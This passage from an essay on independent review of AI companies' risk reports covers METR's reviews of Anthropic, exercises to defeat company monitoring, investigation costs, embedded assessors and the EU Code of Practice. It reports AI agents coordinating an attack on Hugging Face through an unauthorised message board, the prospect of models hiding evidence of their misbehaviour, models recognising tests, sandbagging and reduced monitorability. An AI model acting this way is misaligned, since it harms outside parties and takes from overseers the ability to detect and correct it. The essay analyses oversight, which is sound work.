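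Sometimes the claim changes during a review. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed a version dated 11 February, then received a revised one on 3 March. It had to write a second review and document the differences between the two.

### Testing the company's monitoring

Monitoring has to catch a misaligned model that testing missed, so assessors have begun to test the monitoring too. According to METR's list of publications, *Updates*, one METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had carried out a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a similar result.

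These exercises fit the software view quite well. The monitoring is mostly ordinary systems and rules. Engineers can fix a gap once someone finds it, and the fix will usually help with the next model too. But finding several vulnerabilities in three weeks is weak evidence of how many are left, and it doesn't show whether a model would find them. METR warned in October that AI systems may start covering up evidence of their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect logging and monitoring tools as carefully as any other security system.

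Some of the evidence is about how the company behaves. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists several lapses covered in the August report. Anthropic exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, and it let agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring or restrictions. The first lapse could make every monitor that reads the model's reasoning less reliable. The second directly affects u, because monitors can't catch anything when they aren't running, but no test of a finished model would reveal it.

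METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from AI agents as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use them internally. The same model could pose a higher risk at one company than at another if the companies monitor it differently. For the assessment, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

Preparing for an outside review can improve a company's evidence. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR when they noticed the set containing the fourth break-in, which their first search had missed.

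### What an investigation costs

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reposted by beSpacific, describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research then worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to understand what the agents had done and why. They concentrated on one week of activity.

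In a 14 October post on its approach to risk assessment, METR reportedly said those six days cost about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for the use of a company's models. It reportedly estimated that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost over $10 million.

The table compares these figures with METR's two exercises on monitoring. It prices staff time at $100 an hour, which is probably low for this kind of work, and the first two rows exclude computing costs.

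| Check | Staff | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring | One person, three weeks | $12,000 |
| Attempts to defeat OpenAI's monitoring | Two people, three weeks | $24,000 |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Three people, six days | $400,000 in credits, plus at most $14,400 in staff time |
| Rigorous investigation | Two months | Over $10 million |

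In the six-day investigation, computing cost at least 27 times as much as people. Agents produce far more text than three people can read, so investigators need other models to read it. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, $400,000 pays for one reading of 80,000 transcripts of a million tokens each. The cost rises with transcript length. Anthropic's review of 9.2 million flagged transcripts would cost $92,000 at a cent each, but $46 million if every transcript held a million tokens.

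Two months at the same daily rate would cost about $4 million, even if the investigators worked every day. An estimate of over $10 million therefore implies more intensive work as well as a longer investigation, perhaps with repeated experiments to find out what caused the agents' behaviour.

METR's figure is for investigating an incident, not reviewing a risk report, but it gives some idea of the cost of checking a claim thoroughly instead of reading the developer's argument for it. With two to four risk reports a year, checks on that scale would cost $20 million to $40 million a year for one developer, and $80 million to $160 million for the four in METR's pilot. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in roughly the first half of 2026, enough for seven such investigations if it did nothing else.

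A leading developer could pay these sums more easily than a non-profit. But if the company under review supplies the computing, the assessor depends on that company for the largest part of the budget. The company could then limit the investigation by supplying fewer computing credits, without refusing any request for information.

Giving an assessor access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An assessor that holds the secrets of four AI companies is a more attractive target than one that has read only their public reports, and it has to spend part of its budget on protecting those secrets.

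### Assessors inside the company

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices. At $100 an hour, six people working full time for a year would cost about $1.2 million.

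Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It can instead let outsiders see that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says it aims to narrow the gap between assessors' understanding of its systems and its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

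There is a good practical case for embedding assessors. They don't have to know in advance which document to ask for, and they can look at training and internal use as they happen, instead of receiving a finished model or report a few days before a deadline. METR had learned from the withheld examples in a single document that the public evidence on monitoring was misleading.

Kaur's likelihood ratio helps show how much the access is worth to everyone else. Suppose METR agrees with a claim of low risk 95% of the time when the claim is true. If it would also agree 60% of the time when the claim is false, because the evidence it sees would look much the same, its agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 1.6. If better access reduced the 60% to 20%, the factor would be nearly five. Better access is useful only if it helps assessors notice when a claim is false.

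The first results from closer access were mixed. In the August report, Anthropic also argued that AI had not yet sped up the company's research enough to cross a warning threshold, which it describes as twice the pace of progress before AI began to accelerate the work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

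METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had been harsher about the February report. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR could conclude this without showing that the risk was high, just as a tester can call a test suite too weak without finding a fault.

METR's accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows two limits of access. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. In software testing terms, the assessors had observability but no oracle. They could see much more but still could not settle the question, because nobody has an agreed way to measure how much AI speeds up research.

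The other limit is that readers can't see most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This is better than silent redaction, but readers who doubt METR's interpretation can't test another one against the redacted evidence.

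Cotra (2026) took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature because an auditor checks a definite statement against an agreed method, and AI companies rarely make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. If assessors fill these gaps with private judgement, other researchers can't find the mistakes in it, and standards never develop.

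Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that assessors' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, in comments EconoTimes took from TechCrunch. With a repeatable test, a second team could check the first team's work or apply the same method at another company. It is hard to do either with the impressions of six people inside Anthropic.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small for the job, Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted, and METR is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

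METR's record weakens one part of this criticism. METR has publicly called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequately supported and another far from adequate for its purpose, and Anthropic let it publish both judgments. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank supervisor works for a body that can impose penalties, whereas METR can only publish its findings, with redactions. Publishing may be enough to inform people outside the company, but it can't make Anthropic stop using a model.

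### Rules that fix the effort in advance

A developer that chooses its own test budget can stop before the tests find anything. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is meant to prevent this. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and sets conditions on how developers evaluate them.

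The code's most concrete condition is that evaluation teams must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI, and AISI spent three working days on its sabotage tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Neither was a full evaluation under the code, but they show how short much outside testing has been.

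The code requires a computing budget large enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, but doesn't give a figure. This is probably wise, because a fixed number of tokens would soon be out of date, as AISI's work on hacking showed.

When eliciting a model's abilities, developers must use methods at least as good as the state of the art and try to avoid both underestimating the model and being deceived by it. If the danger is misuse, they have to match what realistic attackers could do to draw out those abilities. Otherwise, the tools and scaffold should match the expected use. The standard for misuse therefore gets stricter as attackers become more skilled or better funded, even if the model stays the same.

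The code also requires suitable access to the model, which can include access to its internal activity and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Without such a version, testers may mistake a refusal to do a task for an inability to do it. Developers must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model counts as similarly safe to one they have already assessed, or they made an early effort to find qualified evaluators and failed.

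These rules exclude the weakest tests, but a fixed amount of effort doesn't guarantee a sensitive test. One person working for 20 business days puts in 160 hours, the same amount of time AISI's audit team had in the first phase of its sandbagging game. At the end of that phase, the team judged one model in five correctly. An evaluator could follow the example in the code and learn very little, unless someone had first measured what such an evaluation can detect.

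### When an old result covers a new model

Full evaluations are expensive and new models arrive every few months, so developers want to reuse results. The EU code allows this under conditions. The developer needs a reference model, which in most cases has been through the whole process of assessment with an acceptable result, and whose design and safeguards the developer knows well. A new model counts as similarly safe with respect to one kind of risk if:

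- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about,
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't add to the risk,
- the developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk.

Software engineers similarly rerun only some of a program's tests after changing one module. They can read the code to see what the change could affect, but a developer who retrains a model has to infer this from the benchmarks, so much depends on the second condition.

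Extending a safety claim from one model to another works best for claims about ability. If a model cannot carry out an attack with generous resources, a weaker model probably can't either. Anthropic relied on this kind of reasoning in February 2026, when it applied its argument about automated research to Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". Anthropic also claimed that its earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which METR (2025) reviewed, covered future models within a specified scope.

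Tendencies don't follow the same order. Claude Sonnet 4 was older than Sonnet 4.5 and misbehaved far more often in Anthropic's tests. A successor can also behave better but be harder to monitor, as GPT-6 Astra was, and a quick test of ability wouldn't detect that change. The third condition would cover it only if the developer had measured monitorability in both models. Developers who measure less know of fewer differences, so they benefit from this wording unless someone enforces their duty to look for differences.

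METR's reasons for accepting Anthropic's rating therefore determine where the rating applies. Because METR relied mainly on the model's limited abilities, its agreement should extend to weaker models that Anthropic uses in the same way, but it gives little reassurance about stronger ones. If METR had relied on the safeguards instead, its agreement would have covered a modestly stronger model, provided the safeguards still worked on it.

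### Stating the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. One assumption is that the developer has thought of all the important ways a model could cause harm. Another is that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the harmful task they stand in for. A third is that the testers got the model to show its full ability. Claims about future models need further assumptions, for example that an easier ability, which serves as a warning sign, will appear before the dangerous one.

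Anthropic's report states many of these assumptions. The table matches them to parts of the report's argument about misalignment. The second row covers tests of tendencies, which rely on the assumption that behaviour in a test is representative of behaviour in use.

| Assumption | Where Anthropic relies on it | Doubt that Anthropic states |
|---|---|---|
| The list of dangers is complete enough | Claim 7 | Some misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected |
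| Tests stand in for real situations | The alignment assessment, under claim 3 | Models may recognise tests more often than believed |
| Testers saw the full ability | Claim 1 | Covert abilities may be stronger than believed |
| Changes give some warning | Use of the result for later models | Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale |

Stating an assumption takes much less work than justifying it. Anthropic spends about nine pages on claim 1 and about two on claim 7, although an overlooked danger would undermine everything else. Claim 6, which matters most if a model turns out to be misaligned throughout, takes up less than a page. Page counts are a crude measure, and an appendix describes the monitoring in more detail, but an assessor with a limited budget can use them to help decide where to start.

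Barnett and Thiergart would go further than disclosure. They think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well, and that evaluation-based regulation should require developers to halt development if tests show unacceptable danger or if the assumptions behind reassuring tests are inadequate. Under that rule, development could have to stop because METR found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, even though METR's best guess was that the risk was low.

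The obvious objection is that this would stop nearly every leading developer, since they all have the same gaps in method. Barnett and Thiergart could reply that the gaps are in the science itself, and that a developer who can't show that a model is safe shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt. The dispute depends on how much worse it is to use a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. Kaur's example put that ratio at 100 to one. Anthropic's report rates the risk in words and doesn't state a ratio, so two readers can accept all eight claims and still disagree about whether a "low" risk is acceptable.
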